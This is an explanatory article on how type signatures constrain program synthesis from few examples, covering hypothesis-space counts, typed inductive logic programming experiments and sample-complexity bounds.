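# Type signatures as constraints on program synthesis from few examples

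## Programs as hypotheses and types as constraints on them

Program synthesis from examples is the automatic search for a program that reproduces a few given input-output pairs and also works on new inputs. Researchers also call it programming by example or program induction. A well-known application is FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that infers a text-editing program from one or two cells the user has filled in.

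A synthesizer, the software that does the searching, needs a language to write programs in. This is often a domain-specific language, a small language with building blocks chosen for one kind of task, such as rearranging text. *Presynthesis* (2026), a paper on speeding up the search, gives the usual definition of the task, which is to find a program in a given language that satisfies a set of input-output examples. Each program the search could propose is a candidate program, and the set of all candidates is the hypothesis space. The term comes from machine learning and fits because each candidate is in effect a guess at the rule behind the examples.

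A type signature cuts this space down by fixing the kinds of data that the program takes and returns, for example a list of integers in and a single integer out. A synthesizer can discard candidates that violate the signature, or avoid building them at all, which can save a lot of work. Whether the signature also reduces the number of examples a learner needs depends on which candidates it removes.

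### Many candidates, and many that fit

A language with five operations is enough to show the difficulty. Its programs take one input, a list of integers x, and may use the constant 0.

| Operation | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| succ | integer → integer | succ(4) = 5 |
| length | list → integer | length([5, 1, 4]) = 3 |
| sum | list → integer | sum([5, 1, 4]) = 10 |
| tail | list → list | tail([5, 1, 4]) = [1, 4] |
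| reverse | list → list | reverse([5, 1, 4]) = [4, 1, 5] |

Here, "list" means "list of integers". A program nests the parts inside one another. For example, succ(length(tail(x))) drops the first element of the input, counts the rest and adds one. The length and sum of the empty list are both 0, but tail fails on the empty list because there is nothing to drop.

Suppose a user supplies one example, [0, 2] → 2. At least four short programs reproduce it, and they disagree on the next list.

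| Program | Output on [0, 2] | Output on [5, 1, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| length(x) | 2 | 3 |
| sum(x) | 2 | 10 |
| sum(tail(x)) | 2 | 5 |
| succ(succ(0)) | 2 | 2 |

Nothing in the example favours one of these over the others. A second example, [5, 1, 4] → 10, would rule out all of them except sum(x). Some pairs of programs are harder to separate. The program succ(length(tail(x))) matches length(x) on every list except the empty one, where it fails, and length(reverse(x)) matches length(x) on every list.

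*Program Synthesis*, a survey by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), says synthesis is hard because the program space is large and because it is difficult to determine what the user wants. The number of programs in any non-trivial language grows exponentially with program size. In the small language, each further layer of nesting multiplies the unrestricted count by five. The survey notes that a leading program optimizer of the time could explore a space of 10^79 programs, whereas discovering an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function for fingerprinting data, would mean exploring a space of 10^5943. Nine years later, *Presynthesis* still describes plain search over a language's grammar as computationally intractable.

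Even if search took no time, a few examples would still leave the intended program ambiguous. Gulwani and colleagues estimate that possibly millions of programs fit the single FlashFill example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.". Most of them overfit, meaning that they reproduce the example but don't perform the transformation the user intended.

A few more examples do not always resolve this. Reversing a list and sorting it in descending order both fit the four pairs [] → [], [0] → [0], [0, 1] → [1, 0] and [0, 1, 2] → [2, 1, 0]. Osera (2015) lists these pairs in *Program Synthesis With Types*, a dissertation on typed synthesis, and says the user's intent, a function that sorts, "seems obvious" from them. An example with an input such as [2, 0, 1] would tell the two functions apart, but the signature list → list would not, because both functions have that type. Synthesizers therefore fall back on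 preferences, such as choosing the smallest program that fits, which Osera reports tends to work well in practice. They can also show the user several programs instead of choosing one.

### Types, signatures and polymorphism

A type labels a kind of data and determines which operations may apply to that data. Type checking a program in the small language takes one rule. If f has type A → B and e has type A, then f(e) has type B; if e has any other type, f(e) has no type.

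The checker works from the inside outwards. In succ(length(tail(x))), x is a list, tail turns a list into a list, length turns that into an integer, and succ turns that into another integer. The program therefore has the signature list → integer. In tail(length(x)), the check fails at tail, which takes only lists, because length(x) is an integer. A program is well-typed if every operation receives data of the type it expects.

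A synthesizer can use types in two ways. It can reject tail(length(x)) for any task, because no signature would make it well-typed. Once it knows that the user wants list → integer, it can also reject reverse(x), which is well-typed but returns a list. It can make both judgements without an actual list. In *Type theory in human-like learning and inference*, Sosa and Ullman (2022) note that a person asked for the sum of 4242 and 523525 can immediately say that the answer will be a number, before calculating it. They propose that people limit the answers they consider in a similar way, though they call this idea speculative.

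Some types in the table are narrower than they need to be. The operation length counts the elements of a list without using their values, so it could have the polymorphic type list of a → integer, where the type variable a stands for any type. Similarly, tail and reverse could have the type list of a → list of a. The operation sum can't be generalized this way because it adds the elements, so they must be numbers. If we added a second input y, a list of words, to the language, length(y) and reverse(y) would be well-typed, but sum(y) would not.

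Milner's *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978) showed how a checker can handle polymorphic types without the programmer writing them down. Each time a program uses a polymorphic operation, the checker replaces each variable in the operation's general type with a particular type, which may differ between uses. Milner's example is map, which applies a function to every element of a list and has the type (a → b) × list of a → list of b, where × joins the types of two arguments. If an expression maps a list of words to their lengths and then maps the lengths to their square roots, a and b are words and integers in the first use of map, and integers and real numbers in the second. The checker generates an equation wherever an argument has to match what a function accepts, and solves the equations by unification, which finds the most general substitution that makes two expressions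 equal. A polymorphic signature also limits what a program can do with the elements of a list, a property known as parametricity.

### Checking before the run and failing during it

In a language without type checking, a synthesizer can build tail(length(x)) and try it on [0, 2]. Since length returns the number 2 and tail expects a list, the run stops with an error. Worse, such a run sometimes continues without an error. Milner describes the Lisp programmer who applies that language's version of tail to something that is not a list and ends up "absurdly adding a property list to an integer". A run-time check also covers only the input at hand, while a static check, made on the program's text before it runs, covers all inputs. Milner proved for a simple language that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", meaning that no run will, for example, add an integer to a truth value.

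That guarantee covers only type errors. The program tail(tail(x)) is well-typed but fails on [7], because the inner tail returns an empty list and the outer one has nothing to drop. The type list does not distinguish empty lists from non-empty ones, so the checker cannot detect the failure in advance.

Every type system also rejects some programs that would have run without error, according to the course notes *Type Systems*. If the small language had a conditional, the program "if 0 = 0 then length(x) else reverse(x)" would always return an integer. But the usual rule requires both branches of a conditional to have the same type, so a checker that follows it would reject the program. Milner acknowledges a less artificial case, a function that applies a given operation to both members of a pair. It could sensibly apply reverse to a list of integers and a list of words, but his system requires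 both members to have the same type and so rejects this use. A programmer can work around such rejections, but they can be more serious for a synthesizer. A typed search never returns a program that the checker rejects, so it cannot succeed if the checker rejects every correct program in the language.

### Inhabited types, and programs as proofs

Before searching for a program of a given type, one can ask whether any program of that type can be built from the available parts. This is the type inhabitation problem.

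In the small language, the signature list → integer has many inhabitants. Suppose instead that the input were an integer n and the user wanted a list. The available values, n and 0, are both integers. Applying succ yields only more integers, and the other four operations all need a list to start from. The signature integer → list is therefore uninhabited, and a synthesizer can report failure without reading any examples. Adding an operation that wraps an integer in a one-element list would give the type infinitely many inhabitants. In this language, deciding whether a type is inhabited only requires checking which types the operations can produce from the ones available. The problem gets harder when functions can take functions as arguments. In the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal language made of little more than functions, it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest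 problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

If each type is read as a proposition and the arrow as "implies", a function of type A → B is a proof that A implies B, since it turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying the function to an argument corresponds to inferring B from "A implies B" and A. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* also matches pairs with "and", a choice between two alternatives with "or", and running a program with simplifying a proof. A type is inhabited, meaning that some program has that type, exactly when the matching proposition has a proof. If the operations of the small language serve as assumptions, length(x) is a proof of "integer" from "list".

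If programs are read as proofs of their types, sum(x) and length(x) prove the same proposition, because they have the same type. Either proof may satisfy a mathematician who only wants to know whether the proposition holds, but a user who wants the sum of a list has no use for its length. *Type-Directed Synthesis of Products* (2015) therefore requires the user to supply input-output examples as well as a type, since many programs can have the same type.

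Typed synthesis from examples grew out of a logical tradition and an inductive one. By Wadler's account, Haskell Curry noticed the link between functions and implication in 1934, and William Howard extended it in a manuscript that circulated from 1969 and was published in 1980. Also in 1969, Cordell Green used a theorem prover to derive programs from complete logical specifications. These specifications were often as hard to write as the programs themselves, so researchers turned to examples. Phillip Summers's system Thesys (1976) constructed Lisp programs from input-output pairs, and inductive logic programming later applied machine learning to programs written as logical rules. For the typed functional language Haskell, Djinn builds programs from type signatures alone, while MagicHaskeller enumerates programs and tests them against the user's examples. Osera's system, Myth, uses types and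 examples together to guide a single search.

### Search cost, sample complexity and success on new inputs

People who say that types "help" a synthesizer may mean any of three things.

Search effort is the computation the synthesizer does before it finds a program that fits the examples. One can measure it in seconds or in candidates tried.

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to find, with high probability, a program that is accurate on new inputs. It describes the learner's performance over many possible draws of examples, so a single successful run does not establish it.

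An experimenter measures success on new inputs by taking the program a learner returned from a particular set of examples, running it on inputs the learner never saw, and counting the correct outputs.

A signature can change one of these and leave the others unchanged. Take a learner that tries shorter programs first and tries length before sum. The user wants sum(x) and gives the example [0, 2] → 2. With the signature list → integer, the learner skips tail(x), reverse(x) and all ill-typed programs, so it searches faster. It still returns length(x), which is wrong. All four programs in the earlier table have the signature list → integer, so the learner cannot use the signature to distinguish them. The example alone already excluded every program that returns a list, because 2 is not a list.

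The polymorphic signature list of a → integer excludes sum(x) and sum(tail(x)), which both fit the example but would not work on a list of words. If the user wants length(x), further examples then have fewer wrong programs to eliminate.

Time limits make the distinction harder to see. Suppose an experimenter allows ten seconds per task, adds signatures, and finds that the synthesizer now gets more tasks right on new inputs. The signatures may have removed wrong programs that fitted the examples, or the synthesizer may have reached programs that it would have found in a minute without signatures, from the same examples. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter has to vary the time limit and the number of examples separately.

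## How many candidate programs a signature removes

### Counting in the small language

Every operation in the small list language takes one argument, so a program is a starting value, x or 0, followed by a sequence of operations. A synthesizer that ignores types has two choices for the starting value and five for each operation, which gives 2·5^d candidate programs with d operations, or 1,250 when d = 4.

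To count the well-typed programs, let L(d) be the number of programs with d operations that return a list, and I(d) the number that return an integer. With no operations there is one of each, x and 0, so L(0) = I(0) = 1. A longer program that returns a list has to apply tail or reverse to a shorter one that also returns a list. A longer program that returns an integer applies either succ to an integer or one of length and sum to a list. This gives the recurrence

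L(d + 1) = 2·L(d)

I(d + 1) = I(d) + 2·L(d)

From the first line, L(d) = 2^d. Putting that into the second line gives I(d) = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^d = 2^(d+1) − 1.

| Operations (d) | All programs | Returning a list | Returning an integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 50 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 16 | 31 |
| 8 | 781,250 | 256 | 511 |
| 12 | 488,281,250 | 4,096 | 8,191 |

The signature list → integer leaves about 2.5% of the programs with four operations and less than 0.07% of those with eight. The share keeps falling because each added operation multiplies the number of candidates by 2 with types and by 5 without them. If types removed a fixed 97.5% of programs at every length, a synthesizer could search only about two operations deeper for the same effort. Instead, a budget of a million candidates covers every integer-returning program of up to 17 operations, compared with 8 if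 the synthesizer ignores types. The search still grows exponentially with program length, so types only delay the point at which it becomes too large.

How far the base drops depends on how the operations connect the types. If we add an operation that wraps an integer in a one-element list, programs can convert integers back into lists. The first line of the recurrence becomes L(d + 1) = 2·L(d) + I(d), and both counts equal 3^d. With four operations, 81 programs out of 2,592 return an integer. The base falls from 6 to 3, a smaller proportional drop than before. In a language whose operations all take and return integers, every program is well-typed and the signature integer → integer removes nothing.

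### Counting programs made of functions

Real languages also let a program define functions and pass them to one another. The lambda calculus has only this ability, which makes it useful for counting programs. Its programs, called terms, consist of variables, function definitions and applications of one term to another. A term is closed if it includes the function definitions that introduce its variables.

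In *Counting and generating lambda terms*, Grygiel and Lescanne (2013) counted the closed terms of each size and checked how many have a simple type. In their measure, each function definition and each application adds 1 to the size, while variables add nothing. Three closed terms have size 2. Two take an argument x and then an argument y; one returns x and the other returns y. The third applies its argument x to itself. It has no simple type, because an x of type A can accept itself as an argument only if A equals A → B for some type B, and no finite type satisfies that equation.

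For the total, let T(n, m) be the number of terms of size n that may use up to m variables from outside. A term of size 0 is just a variable, so T(0, m) = m. For larger terms,

T(n + 1, m) = T(n, m + 1) + Σ T(i, m)·T(n − i, m), with i running from 0 to n.

The first part counts function definitions, whose bodies may use one more variable than the code around them. The sum counts applications, which divide the remaining size between the function and its argument. Because more deeply nested functions can use more variables, the number of closed terms, T(n, 0), grows faster than any fixed exponential.

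Nobody has found a comparable recurrence for typable terms, those with at least one simple type. Whether an application has a type depends on the types of the function and its argument, not just on their sizes. Grygiel and Lescanne therefore checked every closed term up to size 10 to count the typable ones. Tarau (2016), in *A Hiking Trip Through the Orders of Magnitude*, used a faster generator to extend the exact count to size 14.

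| Size | Closed terms | Typable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82 | 40 | 48.8% |
| 6 | 4,741 | 1,564 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 454,283 | 98,529 | 21.7% |
| 10 | 63,782,411 | 9,006,364 | 14.1% |
| 14 | 3,017,325,884,473 | 175,844,515,544 | 5.8% |

In this range, each extra unit of size cuts the typable share by about a fifth. Grygiel and Lescanne estimated the share for larger terms from random samples and found that it falls below 1 in 100,000 beyond size 50. But there are about 10^66 closed terms of size 50, so even if only 1 in 100,000 had a type, about 10^61 would remain.

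Typable terms are also unevenly spread. Among terms of size 25 that begin with many function definitions, 2% to 3% have a type, while Grygiel and Lescanne found large groups of terms beginning with many applications that contain almost no typable terms. The average share can therefore be a poor estimate for the part of the space a particular synthesizer explores.

The share of terms that are typable also depends on how size is measured. *A Natural Counting of Lambda Terms* (Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues, 2015) counts variables too. Each variable adds 1 to a term's size, plus 1 for every function definition between it and the definition that introduces it. The term that takes x, y and z and applies x(z) to y(z) has size 6 in the earlier measure and size 13 in this one. At size 10 in the new measure, 508 of 895 closed terms are typable, or 57%, compared with 14% at size 10 in the old one.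 At size 24 in the new measure, 1,175,422,931 of 5,013,746,254 are typable, or 23%. Both counts use the same typing rules, so the percentage of programs that types remove means little without the size measure.

### Some type or the requested type

A term is typable if it has any type, but a signature specifies a particular one. The typable share is therefore an upper limit on the share of programs a signature leaves, and often a loose one. In the small language, 47 of the 1,250 programs with four operations are well-typed, and 31 of those return an integer. The gap can be wider for lambda terms. Of the 14 closed terms of size 3, nine are typable, and Tarau's list of their types shows that only three have type a → a. All three are roundabout versions of the identity function, which returns its argument unchanged.

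Those three terms also show a kind of waste that types do not remove. A synthesizer can avoid much of it by building only normal forms, terms that evaluation cannot simplify further. According to Grygiel and Lescanne's counts, 36% of the closed terms of size 10 are normal forms. Types alone leave 14%, and the two restrictions together leave 3.6%, or 2,297,954 terms.

A type signature can reduce search time by much less than it reduces the number of candidate programs. Working out the type of a finished term is fast, but Tarau notes that it is inefficient to generate every term and then select those with a given type. His improved generator infers types while it builds each term, so it can abandon a term as soon as two parts clash. It produced all the typable terms of size 10 in 17.1 seconds, while a generator without type inference took 31.4 seconds to produce all the closed terms of that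 size. The typed generator produced a seventh as many terms but took more than half as long, because it still has to solve type equations and work on partial terms that it later abandons.

### Metarules and the relevant ratio

The counts so far concern whole languages, but a user usually wants to know how much types help when a library contains many operations and the task needs only a few. Morel, Cropper and Ong (2019) answered this question for inductive logic programming in *Typed meta-interpretive learning of logic programs*.

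A logic program describes relations instead of functions. The relation length(A, B), for example, holds when B is the number of elements in A. The name of a relation is a predicate, and the predicates supplied to the learner are its background knowledge. In meta-interpretive learning, the learner builds rules by filling in templates called metarules. The chain metarule is

P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B)

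It means that P relates A to B if there is some C such that Q relates A to C and R relates C to B. The learner's job is to choose P, Q and R. Given the predicate parent and some examples of grandparents, it should find

grandparent(A, B) ← parent(A, C), parent(C, B)

For functions, this metarule means applying one operation after another, so length(tail(x)) corresponds to choosing tail for Q and length for R. Another metarule, curry, has the form P(A, B) ← Q(A, B, R) and lets the learner pass one predicate to another, as map requires.

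Suppose the background knowledge also contains k predicates about lists and numbers. An untyped learner can choose any of k + 2 predicates for each of P, Q and R, which makes (k + 2)³ combinations. If the examples are typed as relations between persons, only parent and grandparent fit, so 2³ combinations remain. When k = 10, the number falls from 1,728 to 8.

The general result starts from the size of the untyped space. Suppose there are p predicates and m metarules, each metarule has at most two conditions on the right of the arrow and two arguments per predicate, and a program contains at most n rules. For each rule, the learner picks a metarule and fills up to three places with predicates, so there are about m·p³ possible rules and on the order of (m·p³)^n programs.

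Morel and colleagues call a predicate type relevant if some program that agrees with the types of the background knowledge and the examples can use it. If p′ of the p predicates are type relevant, the relevant ratio is r = p′/p. The proof of their theorem needs only one substitution. A typed learner chooses among rp predicates instead of p, so its space has size

(m·(rp)³)^n = r^(3n)·(m·p³)^n

Types therefore multiply the size of the space by r^(3n). With one metarule, 20 predicates of which half are relevant, and programs of three rules, the space shrinks from 20^9 (about 5 × 10^11) to 10^9, a factor of 512. As in the small language, types change the base of the exponential, here from m·p³ to r³·m·p³. If metarules have up to j conditions, the factor becomes r^((j+1)n).

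The relevant ratio is a coarse measure because it depends only on whether a predicate fits anywhere in a program, not on where it fits. For the signature list → integer, all five operations of the small language appear in some well-typed program, so the ratio is 1 and the theorem guarantees no reduction, although the direct count fell from 1,250 to 31. *Refinement Type Directed Search for Meta-Interpretive Learning of Higher-Order Logic Programs* (Morel, 2021), the master's thesis behind this work, uses a somewhat finer ratio, based on the largest number of predicates that still fit in a rule after the learner has chosen one of them. In the small language this ratio is 4/5, since any operation except succ can follow tail. This is closer to the actual reduction but still misses most of it.

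In other cases the theorem overstates the reduction, because real learners do not search the whole untyped space. Morel measured how the work of an untyped learner grew as he added irrelevant predicates. For programs of up to three rules, the formula predicts growth with the ninth power of p, but a polynomial of degree four fitted the measurements best. For four rules, the formula predicts degree twelve, but the best fit had degree five. Part of the reason is that P must be either the predicate being learned or a helper the learner has invented. This lowers p³ to about p² for each rule, but the measured growth is slower still. Morel concludes that the theory needs refining.

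### How the learner avoids work

Morel's thesis follows one failed attempt in detail. The goal is to explain the example P([true, false, true], [1]), and the learner considers this candidate rule:

inv(A, B) ← tail(A, C), map(C, B, succ)

The rule drops the first element of A and then adds one to each remaining element. An untyped learner starts running the rule by computing the tail, [false, true], then enters map and checks whether 1 is the successor of false. It goes back and tries another rule only after that check fails. A typed learner rejects the rule before running anything, because the rule relates lists of integers to lists of integers and the example begins with a list of truth values.

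If the example is P([1, 0, 1], [1]) instead, the types agree, so the type check does not reject the rule. The typed learner runs the rule and gets further than before, because 1 is the successor of 0. It fails only when map runs out of elements in the second list. The length mismatch is obvious to a person, but ordinary list types do not record length.

The typed learner also works out two types for each helper it invents. If it invents a helper while working on a list of characters, it records the type used there, such as (list of characters, integer), and the most general type the helper's definition allows, such as (list of a, integer). The general type lets it reuse the helper later on a list of integers.

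### What the experiments measured

Morel and colleagues added types to two existing learners, Metagol and HEXMIL. Metagol is written in the logic programming language Prolog and tries substitutions one after another. HEXMIL passes the problem to a solver for answer set programming, another form of logic programming. Before searching, the solver must write out the rules for all the values that might occur, which is called grounding.

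Their first experiment varied the relevant ratio. Each learner received one example, relating 1 to 0, and twenty copies of the successor relation under different names. No sequence of successors leads from 1 to 0, so the learners had to rule out every program of up to three rules. The researchers gave a fraction r of the copies the type (integer, integer) and the rest a dummy type. They raised r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and ran each setting ten times.

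The untyped learners took the same time at every ratio. The typed ones reported almost instantly at r = 0 that no solution existed, and they were faster than the untyped ones at every ratio up to 0.95. At r = 0.5, Morel and colleagues report a saving of about 500% for Metagol and 300% for HEXMIL, presumably meaning that the learners ran about five and three times as fast. Both figures are far below the 512-fold reduction in the space given by the theorem. The gain was smaller for HEXMIL because it spends most of its time on grounding. At r = 1, where types exclude nothing, the typed learners took slightly longer than the untyped ones because they still had to carry and compare the types.

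The second experiment used a task with a solution: learning the program droplasts, which removes the last element of each inner list in a list of lists. The learners received two examples, the three predicates they needed (map, tail and reverse), and up to 25 further predicates drawn at random from a list of ten, with repeats allowed. Typed Metagol found a program that uses map to reverse each inner list, take its tail and reverse it again. Types reduced the learning time in almost all cases, with a clear gap between the two versions of Metagol. HEXMIL's times varied widely, and the researchers could not run it with all 25 extra predicates. Every program the learners returned was fully accurate, with or without types.

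The third experiment tested the learners on five tasks, each with all 24 background predicates, five positive and five negative examples, and a ten-minute limit. The table gives Metagol's mean times over ten runs, with standard errors.

| Task | Untyped (seconds) | Typed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the last element of each inner list (droplasts) | 0.93 ± 0.40 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Keep the capital letters and make them lowercase | 0.41 ± 0.21 | 0.09 ± 0.11 |
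| Keep the even numbers and double them | 0.34 ± 0.11 | 0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Add two to every number in nested lists | 0.67 ± 0.31 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| Find the duplicated character | 4.50 ± 5.92 | 2.09 ± 3.13 |

Typed Metagol was about thirteen times as fast as the untyped version on the two tasks with nested lists and about five times as fast on the next two. On the last task, the standard errors exceed the means, so the evidence that types halved the time is weak. HEXMIL finished only the task with capital letters, in 54 seconds without types and 10 seconds with them. It ran out of time on the other four, with or without types, because the solver had too much to write out in advance.

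These savings are modest in absolute terms, since untyped Metagol already took less than five seconds on average for every task. Morel's thesis gives a reason types can matter less on realistic tasks than in the first experiment. He found that types helped less on droplasts than on artificial tasks with no solution, and attributes this to the values in the examples. When an untyped learner tries a predicate on the wrong kind of value, the attempt often fails immediately, so the examples already rule out some of the programs that types would. The difference is larger when the values don't reveal a mismatch. In another of his tests, typed search needed 83 steps however many irrelevant predicates he added, while the number of steps in the untyped search kept growing.

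### The same program, found sooner

In the third experiment, typed and untyped Metagol were equally accurate on every task. On the task of finding a duplicated character, four of the ten trials ended with a wrong program. Types did not prevent these errors, but they did reduce the time the learner took to reach the wrong program.

Morel proves that the typed and untyped versions of the learner must find identical programs. Both search the same candidates in the same order and stop at the first program that fits the examples, and a correct type check skips only candidates that could never have fitted. The proof assumes that the user has annotated the background knowledge correctly, that the program the untyped learner would find has a type, and that time is unlimited. Under a time limit, the typed learner can score higher on accuracy just because it is faster.

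For the learner in Morel and colleagues' 2019 paper, given the same examples and enough time, types change neither the error nor the number of examples needed, because they remove only candidates that the examples would eliminate anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the smaller space reduces both, which it bases on a general bound relating them to the size of the space.

### Types in later logic program learners

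Some inductive logic programming systems already used types before 2019. Older learners such as Progol and Aleph rely on mode declarations, in which the user states which predicates may appear in a rule, the type of each argument, and whether that argument is an input or an output. Morel and colleagues added polymorphic types and type inference for invented helpers. They also suggested that a learner might invent its own types. It could then treat some strings as postcodes or email addresses instead of plain lists of characters, which would let it rule out more programs.

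Two of the three researchers later introduced Popper, a learner that does not need metarules, in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020). The user lists the predicates that may appear, and Popper also decides which variables each predicate relates, which makes the space much larger. Suppose there are one target predicate and five background predicates, each with two arguments, and a rule can use three variables and one or two conditions. There are then nine ways to write the left side of a rule and 45 possible conditions, which give 1,035 possible right sides and 9,315 rules. With the chain metarule and a fixed target, the same five predicates give only 25 rules.

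Popper handles simple types with one optional constraint, which forbids any variable in a rule from having more than one type. A rule that contains both tail(A, B) and succ(B, C) violates it, because B would have to be both a list and an integer. Popper's central idea is to learn further constraints from programs that fail. Suppose it is learning to find the last element of a list and tries a rule that returns the first. The rule does not produce the right answer for either positive example, one of which is [l, a, u, r, a], so Popper discards it and every version with added conditions, since adding conditions can only remove answers. If a program gives an answer that the examples forbid, Popper discards it and all more general versions.

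Such constraints depend on the examples, whereas a type check can exclude a program before the learner has seen any. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) also reduces the space before the search begins. In an earlier thesis, Morel tried refinement types, which attach logical conditions to ordinary types. They excluded more programs, such as the one with the wrong list lengths, but took a long time to check.

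## When a smaller space means fewer examples

Morel and colleagues infer that a typed learner needs fewer examples because its hypothesis space is smaller. They rely on the Blumer bound, a standard result in learning theory that uses the size of the space to calculate a sufficient number of examples. The bound is correct, but types can lower this number without lowering the number a learner actually needs.

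### The finite-class bound

Let H be a finite hypothesis space containing |H| programs. Each example is an input drawn independently from a fixed distribution, paired with its correct output. H contains at least one program that is correct on every input. A program's error is the probability that it gives a wrong output on a new input from the same distribution.

The user sets ε, the largest error they will accept, and δ, the largest acceptable probability that the learner returns a program with an error above ε. The number of examples the learner needs to meet both tolerances is m.

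Call a program bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad program gives the right output on one random input with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad programs, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that some bad program fits all the examples is at most

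|H|·(1 − ε)^m ≤ |H|·e^(−εm)

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With this many examples, the learner can return any program that fits them all, and its error will be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) credit this result to Blumer and colleagues (1987) in their paper on *SynGuar*, a method for deciding when a synthesizer has enough examples.

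Suppose a logic program learner has 24 predicates, of which 6 are type relevant, and builds programs of three rules from one metarule. Each rule has three places for a predicate, so a program has nine. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and assumes the learner checks a million candidates per second.

| | Without types | With types |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 24^9 ≈ 2.6 × 10^12 | 6^9 ≈ 10^7 |
| Time to check them all | 31 days | 10 seconds |
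| Examples that are enough | 316 | 192 |

Types divide the size of the space by 262,144, which reduces the work of an exhaustive search by the same factor. The bound on the number of examples falls by only 39%, because it depends on the logarithm of the space's size. Dividing that size by F subtracts ln(F)/ε from the bound, so at ε = 0.1 each halving lowers the bound by about seven examples.

The bound applies only to random examples, and people who write examples by hand rarely choose them at random. Osera's four pairs fit both reversing and sorting because all the inputs are in ascending order, and more pairs of that kind would not distinguish the two. A careful user can also do better than random by choosing an input on which the remaining candidates disagree.

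### Candidates that crash and candidates that fit

The derivation allows every bad program a probability of (1 − ε)^m of fitting the examples, but a program that crashes on every input has no chance of fitting them. Suppose every program that the types exclude in the worked case either crashes on every input or returns the wrong kind of data. These programs then add nothing to the sum, which leaves only the 6^9 well-typed programs. So 192 examples are enough for the untyped learner too, although it still has to try the other 2.6 trillion candidates.

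The same thing happens in the small list language, on a scale one can check by hand. Suppose the user wants the sum of a list, and the candidates are the 1,250 programs with exactly four operations.

| Examples given | Candidates left without types | Candidates left with list → integer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,250 | 31 |
| [0, 2] → 2 | 6 | 6 |
| [0, 2] → 2 and [5, 1, 4] → 10 | 1 | 1 |

The signature excludes 1,219 programs, but the first example would remove all of them anyway, because each one either stops with an error or returns a list. The example also removes 25 well-typed programs. The program left at the end is sum(reverse(reverse(reverse(x)))), which is equivalent to sum(x). The signature lowers the bound from 102 examples to 65, yet after one example the two learners have the same candidates. Similarly, rejecting the ill-typed rule in Morel's thesis that applied succ to false early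 saved computation but did not reduce the number of examples needed.

Types reduce the number of examples needed when they exclude programs that would run and fit the examples. Suppose an order contains a price, a minimum charge and a month number, all integers, and the user wants max(price, minimum), the larger of the first two. The program max(price, month) also runs, and it usually gives the same answer because most prices are larger than both other numbers. If the two programs disagree on one order in five, the wrong one fits five random examples with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. It takes 14 examples to bring that probability below 5%.

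A signature made only of integers allows both programs. If the library instead has separate types for money and months, and max compares only values of the same type, then max(price, month) is ill-typed and the learner needs no examples to exclude it. *HOUDINI* (2018), a system that composes neural networks, uses types to make a similar distinction. It represents a truth value as a real number between 0 and 1, and its types track whether a vector has passed through a sigmoid, a function that maps numbers into that range. Without this distinction, a program could use the wrong kind of vector and still run without an error, because both kinds are lists of numbers.

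Examples can also fail to rule out an ill-typed program if the type error is in a branch that few inputs reach. If the target function is sum, a program that returns sum(x) for lists with fewer than ten elements and reverse(x) for longer ones fits every example with a short list. The type checker rejects it immediately, but a learner without types can't rule it out until it gets an example with a long list.

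In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) capture the difference by defining the potential for overfitting as the number of candidates that fit the examples but do not meet the full specification of the task. In the four-operation case it is 5 after the first example, with or without types. Padhi and colleagues prove that it can't rise when the space shrinks. It falls only if the programs removed include a wrong one that fits the examples.

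### Why the bound is only an upper limit

The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, so a learner may need far fewer. The derivation treats every bad program as having an error barely above ε, although most wrong programs fail much more often. It also counts length(x) and length(reverse(x)) as two separate risks, although the same examples eliminate both. The bound also has to hold for any distribution of inputs and any way of choosing among the programs that fit the examples.

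In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared the bound with measured accuracy. They had the language model GPT-5 write up to five Python programs from a set of examples, discarded invalid ones, and kept the program with the fewest errors on examples the model had not seen. In one task, each input was a string of 100 bits, and its label depended on whether the number of ones in ten fixed positions was even or odd. With 200 examples, the bound guaranteed only 0% accuracy, but the chosen program scored 100% on the test strings.

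Their figures also show how much the guarantee depends on the way one counts candidates. For the same task, target program and 1,000 examples, the guaranteed accuracy is 47% if one counts all strings of characters as long as the target, and 77% if one counts strings of Python tokens, such as names and operators. Most strings of characters are not valid programs, so leaving them out improves the guarantee without helping the learner.

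There is also a lower limit on the number of examples a learner needs. A set of m yes-or-no labels can form at most 2^m patterns, so it can't distinguish more than 2^m programs. There are about 2^44 ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so a learner that starts with no preference among them needs at least 44 examples to be sure of finding the right one. Consistent with this limit, the learned program scored 49% with 10 examples, no better than guessing, and 100% with 100 examples.

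Padhi and colleagues prove a worst-case result that also involves a logarithm. A learner needs no examples if the language can express only one function. If the language can express every function from a finite set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y, then for every learner there is some problem that requires an example for each of the |X| inputs. There are |Y|^|X| such functions, so the number of examples is the base-|Y| logarithm of the number of functions. The result depends on the number of distinct functions, so removing a second way of writing the same function doesn't change it.

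Wang and colleagues get a tighter bound by collecting some examples and replacing |H| with the number of programs that fit them. They then use this number to calculate how many further examples are enough. The further examples have to be fresh because the remaining programs already fit the earlier ones.

One of their tasks was to join the first four words of a string with commas. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the calculation went as follows.

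| Examples so far | Programs that still fit | Further examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 | 2,018 |
| 12 | 18 | 137 |

The total is 149 examples. Before the first example the space is infinite, so the original bound gives no number. If types exclude only programs that the early examples have already removed, this calculation gives the same result with and without types.

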